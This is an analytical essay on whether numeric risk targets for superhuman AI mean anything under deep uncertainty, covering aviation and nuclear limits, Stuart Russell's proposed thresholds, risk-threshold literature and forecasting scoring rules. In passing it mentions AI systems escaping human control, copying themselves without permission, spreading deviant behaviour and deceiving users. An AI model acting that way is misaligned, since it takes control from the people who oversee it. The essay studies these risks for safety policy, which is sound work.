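# Whether numeric reliability targets for aligned superhuman AI mean anything under deep uncertainty

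## What a numeric reliability target is and what makes uncertainty deep

A numeric reliability target is a stated maximum probability that a system will fail in a specified way. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such targets since the 1980s. Some researchers want the same for superhuman AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. They think a developer should build such a system only after showing that the chance of catastrophe is below a number such as one in a million. The developer would also try to make the system aligned, so that it does what people want, and the target would limit the chance that this attempt ends in disaster. Critics answer that nobody can estimate that chance because nobody has built such a system, and that anyone who quotes a figure claims to know more than they do.

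### Targets and estimates

A target is a choice about how much risk to accept, while a risk estimate is a judgement or calculation of how much risk there is. Both are probabilities, so they are easy to confuse, and a decision needs both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the usual procedure in other industries. A company or its regulator sets a limit in advance. The company then estimates the risk of its plan and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is higher, the company adds safety measures and estimates again.

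In US aviation, the limit for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries with two such limits, companies must make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it gained.

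According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is the target for an aircraft's safety argument, not a measured rate.

AI risk figures in newspapers are often estimates with no accompanying target. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior staff member at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*. His estimate does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Conversely, a company could adopt a one-in-a-million target and have no idea whether it meets it.

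AI companies mostly work without such limits. Their safety policies rest on capability thresholds, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) documents. These are levels of AI ability at which extra safeguards become mandatory, and they don't specify a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies against a list of criteria, gives OpenAI's policy 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. That policy reserves its top level for capabilities that "present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", and no one can check an estimate against the word "meaningful". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help an AI system might give to someone building a biological weapon, arguing that regulators need a quantity to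 enforce the rule consistently.

### Failure, unit and scope

A probability such as "one in a million" gives no information about safety unless the reader also knows what counts as a failure, whether the probability is per hour, per use or per decision, and which systems and what period it covers.

Take an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per copy per day, and suppose that a million copies run for a year. The expected number of failures is copies times days times chance:

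1,000,000 × 365 × 0.000001 = 365

If a million copies of an AI each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, there will be one failure a day on average. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that a very small failure rate can still lead to many failures over millions of uses. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, and a year without any failure is practically impossible. To limit the chance of any failure across all the copies in a year to one in a million, the developer would have to reduce each copy's daily chance of failure to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 365 million times smaller than one in a million.

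It is doubtful that copies of one AI system fail independently, since they share the same trained parameters. Suppose all million copies fail together or not at all, with a one-in-a-million chance each day. The expected number of copy failures in a year is still 365, but the chance of any failure during the year is only about one in 2,700, and a failure would involve all million copies at once. Self-replication could also link failures, because one deviant system could pass its deviation on to many others. The same per-copy target, with the same expected number of failures, is therefore compatible with either about one minor failure a day or a rare disaster.

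A target for the error rate limits the risk of catastrophe only if there is also an argument that the errors it allows cannot cause one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a draft safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One part limits how often the system gives wrong answers, and another has to establish that a system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Because the developers cannot tell where their training signal goes wrong, the paper treats every error as the worst possible one and then tries to show that the system cannot take enough bad actions to cause such an outcome.

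For catastrophes, even the definition of the event is unclear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes could be "similarly bad". One person may count a permanent loss of human control while everyone stays alive, and another may count only deaths. If both adopt a one-in-a-million target for "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", they have set limits on different events.

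*Safety Cases* (2024) calculates the probability that at least one AI subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome during the deployment window without meaningful help from the others. This specifies the probability almost completely, because it defines the failure, the period and the set of systems, but the answer still depends on what people do during that window. If developers withdraw all their systems after the first clear attempt at catastrophe, the probability is roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before they catch any. If they reacted more slowly, the probability would be higher for the same software.

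Some targets also need a baseline. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A limit on the total likelihood would also count the attacks that criminals would have carried out without AI.

### Three readings of a probability

Once the terms are fixed, people can still disagree about whether the probability is an observed frequency, the output of a model, or a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability.

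An observed frequency is the number of failures in a given number of cases. It describes a group and applies only loosely to any one member. The economist Frank Knight illustrated this with fire insurance in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Insurers can learn how often buildings of a certain type burn, but "no one would assert confidently" that a particular building has a definite chance of burning on a particular day. The group chosen, which statisticians call the reference class, can also mislead. Knight repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population back home. This isn't evidence that the climate was healthy, because the population back home also included infants and the old.

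Catastrophe from superhuman AI has no such group because it has never happened, and if it takes the form of extinction, nobody will be left to record it. Frequencies exist for some contributing factors, such as how often a model errs in testing.

Models are useful here because they combine such inputs into a probability for an event that nobody has observed. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year and each causes a loss of random size. The chance of at least one event in a year is then 1 − e^(−*r*), or just under 1 per cent at *r* = 0.01, and the expected yearly loss is *r* times the average loss. But someone has to supply *r*, which requires having thought of the kinds of event it covers, and *Dark Speculation* stresses how hard it is to foresee the plausible routes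 to extreme harm. The inputs may also be missing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports an attempt to derive common numeric limits from risk models, and it found the evidence too thin to support a limit for biological weapons.

You can have a credence without such data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic way of measuring credences, which uses bets. If 30p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays £1 when an event happens, your credence in the event is 30 per cent. These prices must be consistent with each other. Suppose you give two mutually exclusive events credences of 20 and 30 per cent, but give 40 per cent to the claim that one or the other will happen. Someone can sell you the two separate bets for 50p and buy the combined bet from you for 40p. The payouts cancel, so you lose 10p whatever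 happens. Philosophers call credences coherent if no set of bets at the matching prices guarantees you a loss.

Coherence is a weak test, because a person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a person who puts it at one in two can both pass it. Using bets to measure a person's probability also works less well for extinction, since a winner could not spend the money. The usual fix is to ask what odds a person considers fair, whether or not they would bet. People may also consider a range of odds fair, which raises the separate problem of how to act on a range.

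Credences can still guide action without measured frequencies behind them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers what he would owe his grandson if he came to believe there was a 30 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within five years. He also calculates that, with a world population of over eight billion, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

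But a regulator who asks a developer to *show* that the risk is below one in a million wants to know how strongly the evidence supports the claim, not just that the developer sincerely believes it. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that such evidential probabilities exist independently of what anyone believes. Others doubt it. The dispute matters for AI because the frequency and model-based readings are hard to apply there. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists three things that aviation has and alignment lacks: base rates, a system whose behaviour stays stable over time, and a manageable list of the ways it can fail. Without base rates there is no frequency to quote, and without the other two an engineer has little to build a trustworthy model from. That leaves credence as the only reading available for the catastrophe as a whole.

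### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Later writers have described this situation using Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He called the rest "uncertainty", which he thought usually arises because a situation is so nearly unique that no one can group it with similar cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who has no table of sufficiently similar decisions from which to work out the chance of having misjudged.

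Knight thought such people still use probabilities. The manufacturer estimates how the venture will turn out, then estimates how far to trust that first estimate, and both influence what he does. Knight also thought the line between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree, since hardly anything is so unusual that it resembles nothing else.

Knight held that when only one instance is at issue, the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes "no difference for conduct", because a person treats an opinion about the odds like any other odds. But he added that sensible people rarely see a choice as wholly isolated, since they make many choices in a lifetime and the errors partly cancel. His one exception was a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Building a system that might kill everyone looks like such a decision for the whole species. If so,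 Knight's distinction doesn't rule out acting on a credence. It matters more for whether one party can prove a figure to another, which a target requires.

Later work on decisions deals with many parties at once and uses a broader definition of deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the models that describe how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. Because disagreement counts as well as ignorance, the parties can be deeply uncertain even when each is privately confident.

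AI catastrophe meets all three conditions. On the model, Gowers recalls a conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. On the probabilities, Hubinger's figure contrasts with the view of Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne, who told Mint (*AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026) that the risks are serious but unlikely to become catastrophic in the immediate future. On values, Koessler and colleagues say that anyone who sets a limit has to weigh harms against benefits, among other trade-offs, and there is no agreement on how to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against a small chance of extinction.

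### What "meaningful" can mean

The question of whether a numeric target means anything under these conditions has three parts. Could people say what would breach the target? Can anyone check that a system meets it? Do people make better decisions when someone has stated it?

These questions can have different answers. A limit of one in a million per year on human extinction caused by any AI system is meaningful because it specifies the failure, the unit and the scope, but there may be no test that could show a given system meets it. The aviation figure may make aircraft safer because engineers design towards it, even though no one has measured it directly. A clear number may also do harm. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods built on prediction can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep.

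People in the field hold three views. Some think a stated limit disciplines decisions by making it harder to go ahead with a risk that other industries would refuse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is among them, and according to Mint he contrasts AI companies' own estimates with a reactor limit of one in ten million a year. Others think the numbers are more exact than the evidence allows, and that a limit nobody can check misleads the public and rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate. A third group, which includes Koessler and colleagues, wants numeric limits to inform decisions, mainly by helping companies set their capability thresholds, but not to settle them alone.

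## The view that explicit numbers discipline decisions

Stuart Russell bases his case for a numeric target on the risk people accept from nuclear power. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* quotes his argument from late 2025 that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown per year, then "an acceptable chance of extinction has got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

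Russell wants governments to enforce the limit before release. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, Russell likened this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026), he would rather put up a barrier and let a company pass only after it has demonstrated that its system is safe, as aircraft makers and drug companies must. At a conference in Munich, he said developers should have to show that the risk of losing control of a system is below a defined threshold, as Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*.

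### Where one in 100 million comes from

Russell's comparison makes the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit, a small step given the difference in harm. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell puts the death toll of the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000. The world's population is about two million times larger than that. A rule that allowed the same expected number of deaths from either event would need an extinction limit of one in 20 trillion per year, two million times stricter than the meltdown limit. Russell's limits allow 0.0004 expected deaths a year from a reactor and between 8 and 80 a year from AI.

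Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that sets the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 10 × *N* deaths at 10⁻⁵ / *N*². The limit is one in ten million for an accident that kills 100 people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so it falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The rule wasn't meant for extinction, but extending it to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻²³ per year. Russell's figure is lenient by this standard. This supports his conclusion, but it also shows that his figure doesn't follow from the reactor limit and that the factor of 10 to 100 is his own judgement.

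He gave a different justification on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". An asteroid that killed everyone would be as bad as an AI that did, so this comparison doesn't require scaling between harms of different sizes.

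But nobody chose the risk from asteroids, so the fact that people live with it is weak evidence that they would accept another risk of the same size. An AI industry that just met the limit would double the total risk. US nuclear regulators are much stricter. Their safety goals limit the risk of sudden death that a plant adds for people living nearby to 0.1 per cent of the accident risk they already face. Applying the same rule to Russell's asteroid figure would give an extinction limit of one in 100 billion per year.

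Russell has also varied the figures. In Munich he gave the acceptable meltdown risk as one in a million, ten times looser than in the Whitworth interview, and kept one in 100 million for extinction. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. He doesn't want to forbid superhuman AI for ever, though a literal zero would do so, because no amount of evidence can show that a risk is zero. In the same interview he said that a letter he had signed asked developers to hold off on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people in every respect, until scientists were convinced that it could be made safe and the public broadly accepted it.

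He also told Handelsblatt that it is hard to define "safe" for AI. An aeroplane should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but people can use a general-purpose AI system in countless ways, with equally varied possible harms. He therefore proposes behavioural red lines, specific things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. An inspector can catch a system crossing a red line without estimating any probability. His numeric limit instead sets how much assurance a developer owes the public before release.

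### Converting one-off chances to yearly ones

The claim that AI is "100,000 to a million times" too dangerous compares a yearly limit with estimates that mostly have no period attached. Whitworth lists a 10 per cent estimate from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, 20 per cent from Musk and 25 per cent from Amodei. None of them comes with a number of years. If the chance of catastrophe over *T* years is *p*, and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is

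1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

A 10 per cent chance over ten years is then about 1.05 per cent a year. The table compares several such conversions with both ends of Russell's range.

| Total chance of extinction | Period | Chance per year | Multiple of one in 100 million | Multiple of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10 million |
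| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1 million |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

Russell's "100,000 to a million" matches the third row, which spreads a 10 per cent chance over a century. He may not have calculated it that way, but the claim is correct on that assumption and too low on the others. The gap of 10 million that Koch reports from the Munich talk matches the first row, which treats the whole 10 per cent as the risk of a single year. In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint. Dividing estimates of 10 to 50 per cent by one in 100 million, without converting them to yearly chances, gives that range.

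The yearly risk may not be constant. Perhaps most of it comes in the first months after someone builds a superhuman system, and people who survive those months are fairly safe. In that case the first row applies to the year the system is built, and Russell's figure understates the gap. Closing the gap would take an implausible assumption, because a 10 per cent chance would have to be spread over about ten million years to fall to one in 100 million per year.

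So his multiplier could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, depending on the period, but each version supports the same conclusion.

### What a limit adds to an estimate

Russell's argument is about how strict the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues explain why companies or regulators should state a limit at all, and their reasons would apply equally to a limit much looser than his.

Koessler and colleagues favor limits on risk mainly because these directly concern harm to the public. A company that releases an AI system keeps the revenue, while outsiders bear much of the damage if criminals misuse it. Capability thresholds and limits on the computing power used to train a system are only proxies for that damage, and they can restrict a harmless system. A limit on, say, expected deaths per year covers what outsiders care about, so it can help keep companies to a risk that society accepts.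 This only works if society has a say in the number. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set it, and they suggest public consultation, which US nuclear regulators have used.

Numeric limits can also make safety spending consistent. Suppose a million dollars would prevent one expected death if a company spent it on safeguards against hacking, or ten if it spent it on safeguards against biological weapons. The company should choose the second. But a company with one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology has no common unit for comparing the two, and may have accidentally set them at very different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would be enough to make spending consistent, without any limit.

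Limits in other industries are also inconsistent with each other. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey which found that the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. But because these limits are numeric, we can calculate that the Swiss one is 100,000 times stricter, which we can't do with two companies' definitions of "severe".

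A limit also connects a risk estimate to a decision, because an estimate above the limit triggers a step that the company has chosen in advance. Without a limit, the company can read the estimate and carry on as before. The step can be less drastic than cancellation. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the company could have to notify its board or the regulator, who might have a veto, or run further tests.

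Fixing the limit early matters because a company that has spent heavily on a system, and then learns that the risk is 2 per cent, has a strong motive to decide that 2 per cent is acceptable. That is harder to do if it has already published a limit of 0.01 per cent. The company may then be tempted to underestimate the risk instead. To guard against this, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate the risk at each stage of a possible biological attack, so that no one assessor controls the total.

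Their last reason is that rules requiring specific safeguards become outdated. A required safeguard may be obsolete a year later, and companies have no incentive to look for a better one. If the regulator instead sets a limit on risk, each company can choose its own method and may find a cheaper or more effective one. The drawback is that the regulator has to check each company's reasoning case by case and may have to produce its own estimates, which requires a lot of expertise.

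These benefits depend on accurate estimates to different degrees. Consistent spending needs only relative accuracy, because a company whose estimates are all ten times too low still ranks its safeguards in the right order. Automatic action is the most exposed to error, because an estimate ten times too low can clear a system that should have failed. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would not base decisions on a limit alone until estimates improve.

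### Whoever proceeds accepts some risk

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to train or release a system, even if they feel it would be more honest to give no figure than one they can't justify. In their example, a company's release makes it 0.01 percentage points more likely that someone acquires a biological weapon, and the company accepts that increase whether or not anybody writes it down. It's hard to decide how much risk is acceptable, because people disagree about the value of a life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be. But companies already settle those questions implicitly each time they release a system, and Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty as a reason to start the public discussion sooner.

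Writing the figure down shows people how much risk they are accepting. A 0.01 per cent chance of human extinction may sound negligible, but in a population of eight billion it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Gowers's calculation for a 0.1 per cent cut in the risk is useful for the same reason. Nobody can measure whether mathematicians who take up AI safety would achieve that cut, but the calculation shows that even a small effect would be worth a great deal.

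Explicit numbers also matter because the people who accept the risk are not the only ones who bear it. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell's complaint that governments let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". People who haven't agreed to a risk have a strong claim to know how large the decision-makers think it is, and a stated figure gives them an estimate they can dispute.

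Still, the fact that everyone has to accept some risk doesn't show that people choose better when they put a number on it. Someone who crosses a road accepts a risk without having a number in mind, and if you insisted on one, they might just make it up. Waiting is also a risky choice, because a government that delays superhuman AI accepts the loss of whatever the technology would have achieved in the meantime, including cures for people who will die without them. Refusing to give a number therefore isn't a neutral position.

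### Numbers against words

The closest evidence on that point comes from world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of numeric forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to the coarser categories that people express with phrases such as "likely" or "remote". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, so the finer distinctions that many foreign-policy experts had dismissed as arbitrary contained real information.

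This is good evidence against replacing "10 per cent" with "a serious risk" when the forecaster has some skill. It's much weaker evidence for a limit of one in a million, because errors in such small probabilities barely affect accuracy scores. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of *p* and you forecast *q*, your expected score is worse by (*q* − *p*)² than if you had forecast *p*. Forecasting 75 per cent when the true chance is 65 per cent therefore worsens the expected score by 0.01. Forecasting one in 10,000 when the true chance is one in a million worsens it by about 0.00000001, a million times less.

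A forecasting tournament could not distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in ten thousand, although for human extinction these imply 8,000 and 800,000 expected deaths. A study showing that precision helps in the middle of the probability scale therefore doesn't settle whether anyone can tell one tiny probability from another.

Tournament questions also resolve soon enough to score, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Someone who forecasts the chance of extinction over the next century gets no such feedback.

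### Why a rough estimate can show a breach

Advocates of limits can argue that a rough estimate is enough to show that a system fails. If the limit is one in a million and the estimate is 10 per cent, the system fails even if the estimate is 10,000 times too high. Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, put the risk of extinction between 5 and 50 per cent, according to Handelsblatt. That range is too wide for most purposes, but even its lower end is 50,000 times the limit.

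Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the point with a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers could decide whether to fly without knowing if the true figure was 4 or 14 per cent.

The argument holds even if you strongly doubt the people who make the estimates. If you are 99 per cent sure that the risk is zero, and leave a 1 per cent chance that the pessimists are right about the 10 per cent, your overall estimate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. That is 1,000 times the limit of one in a million. To meet the limit, you would have to be 99.999 per cent sure that the pessimists are wrong, and it's hard to be that sure of anything about a technology that nobody has built yet.

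It is far easier to show that a system breaches a numeric reliability target than to show that it meets one. To demonstrate a risk of one in a million, a company has to rule out all kinds of error to a very high standard, while a critic only has to show that one route to disaster isn't extremely unlikely.

Russell argues that nothing the experts and chief executives have said gives reason to believe the risk is anywhere near one in 100 million. He doesn't claim that their estimates are good. He testified that he didn't know where Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had got a figure of 25 per cent, other than as a best guess. He thinks it is very difficult to put any reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. If developers have the burden of proof, they fail to meet it whether the estimate is high or no one can produce one.

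The main disagreement is over who should bear that burden. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* puts it on the people who warn of catastrophe. It argues that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, yet the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability. This is a fair objection to multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion lives. It has less force against the breach argument, which doesn't multiply anything. That argument uses severity to set how strict the limit is, then compares two probabilities.

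But the objection does apply to the 10 per cent itself. Someone who thinks the warnings have no evidence behind them will also reject the 1 per cent chance that they are right. Russell would reply that aircraft makers and drug companies have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and that critics don't have to prove the danger first. He is right about those industries. But their regulators have agreed tests that a company can pass to show its product is safe, and a developer of superhuman AI has none, so at present the same requirement would work as a ban.

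The breach argument also supports numbers less than it appears to. If the estimate is 10 per cent, the system fails whether the limit is one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100, and most people would reject it even if there were no limit. The exact limit matters only when estimates are close to it, and those estimates are the hardest to make.

### Limits borrowed from industries with smaller benefits

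A critic could accept all this and still say that one in a million, or one in 100 million, is the wrong limit for AI. Regulators chose such figures for power stations and aircraft. If superhuman AI could cure most diseases, people might reasonably accept more risk from it than from a reactor, since electricity can be generated in other ways.

The objection is right about how regulators set limits. Koessler and colleagues identify three methods: looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. They find that most regulators have copied other industries. Shipping regulators are among the few that have attempted a systematic cost-benefit analysis. They worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to ships, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out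 that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a fundamental scientific discovery may earn the company little.

However, a limit can take benefits into account. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should always count benefits when setting the limit, and allow a looser one for a more beneficial technology. A company then can't use its own product's benefits to justify exceeding the limit. US nuclear regulators took a similar approach when they compared nuclear power with coal. As Koch reports it, Russell's own analogy also includes benefits, since he says people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards.

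AI's benefits would have to be enormous to justify the estimated risk. Suppose regulators valued AI so highly that they allowed 1,000 times the risk Russell does, or one in 100,000 per year. A 10 per cent chance spread over a century would still be about 100 times the limit, and the same chance within a decade about 1,000 times.

Someone who expects AI to save many millions of lives a year could defend an even looser limit. Whether they're right depends on the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and waiting are equally good. That calculation shouldn't credit superhuman AI with benefits that people could get without it. Russell told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits don't require artificial general intelligence. His example is a specialised system that predicts how proteins fold, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. If narrower systems can deliver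 most of the cures, the case for a looser limit rests only on what superhuman AI would add and how much sooner it would arrive.

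## The view that the numbers are false precision

People whose estimates put AI risk far above any limit often admit that they are guessing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, recently told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe was "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford quotes both remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

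In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on estimates of existential risk from AI because those estimates have no solid basis. They don't object to forecasting in general, and they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. When they republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they pointed out that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI.

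### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. If the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would want to see their evidence, because stating a belief as a percentage gives it no extra authority. They think a forecaster can appeal only to past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

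Past cases give good risk estimates for car insurance, where the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. Choosing similar cases is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, notes that Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet forecasters could treat it as one of many failed negotiations, or as one of many withdrawals from international agreements. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, people have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superhuman AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

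Calling the figure a credence doesn't remove the problem of choosing a reference class. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against P(doom), draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that this choice affects every kind of probability for a one-off event. Someone who thinks of human extinction from AI as a new technology going wrong will reach a different figure from someone who thinks of it as a catastrophe for a species, and both can be coherent.

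A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is asteroid impact, which they treat as the exception among extinction risks. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they know how impact frequency changes with energy and can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have observed. They use nuclear test data and some physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and collapse global agriculture. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that size.

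Estimating the risk of large asteroid impacts from small ones works because the same physical process governs both, and nobody knows of such a process for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the asteroid physics, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI. The risk from AI also depends on what companies and governments do, partly in response to the forecasts, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people think about it.

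Tetlock is involved in a project that resembles the asteroid method. Harford describes it as a set of AI forecasters that predict AI-caused disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses by observing the smaller ones. That would be true if large disasters were scaled-up versions of small ones. But a billion-pound fraud and an AI system that escapes human control may have quite different causes, and then we would learn little about extinction by counting frauds.

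Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster's judgement still needs past cases or a theory behind it, so calling an estimate subjective only spares the forecaster from explaining it. They point to a months-long tournament in 2022 in which high estimates from AI experts and low estimates from skilled forecasters differed by at least a factor of 100. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

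A forecaster can use tests to measure how often an AI model deceives its users, and judgement to fill in the rest. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, this helps less than it would in other fields. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists fed hospital admissions data into models that they could check against actual deaths. No comparable model connects a deception rate in a laboratory to the chance of extinction, so judgement has to supply almost all of the final figure.

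### What a track record can show

Forecasters who can't explain a number might still ask for trust because they have been right before. We can check their record with the Brier score, where lower is better, or the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect logarithmic score is zero, and worse scores are more negative. The table compares two forecasts of the same event.

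| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log score if the event doesn't happen | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise errors differently. Suppose one forecaster says 1 per cent when the true chance is one in a million, and another says one in a million when the true chance is 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, each mistake adds an average of 0.0001 per forecast to the penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the overestimate adds 0.01 and the underestimate adds 0.08. The logarithmic penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecaster has called it impossible. By contrast, *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that the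 Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent. F is the better forecaster by construction, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score.

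They argue as follows. Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here.

1. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability is below ε, which is 1 per cent of the time.
2. Even then the difference is small. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and to ε³ under the Brier score.
3. Luck makes individual scores vary a lot, with a variance of about 0.1. Over *N* forecasts, the average score has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
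4. F's advantage stands out only when this standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage. So *N* has to be about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score, and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

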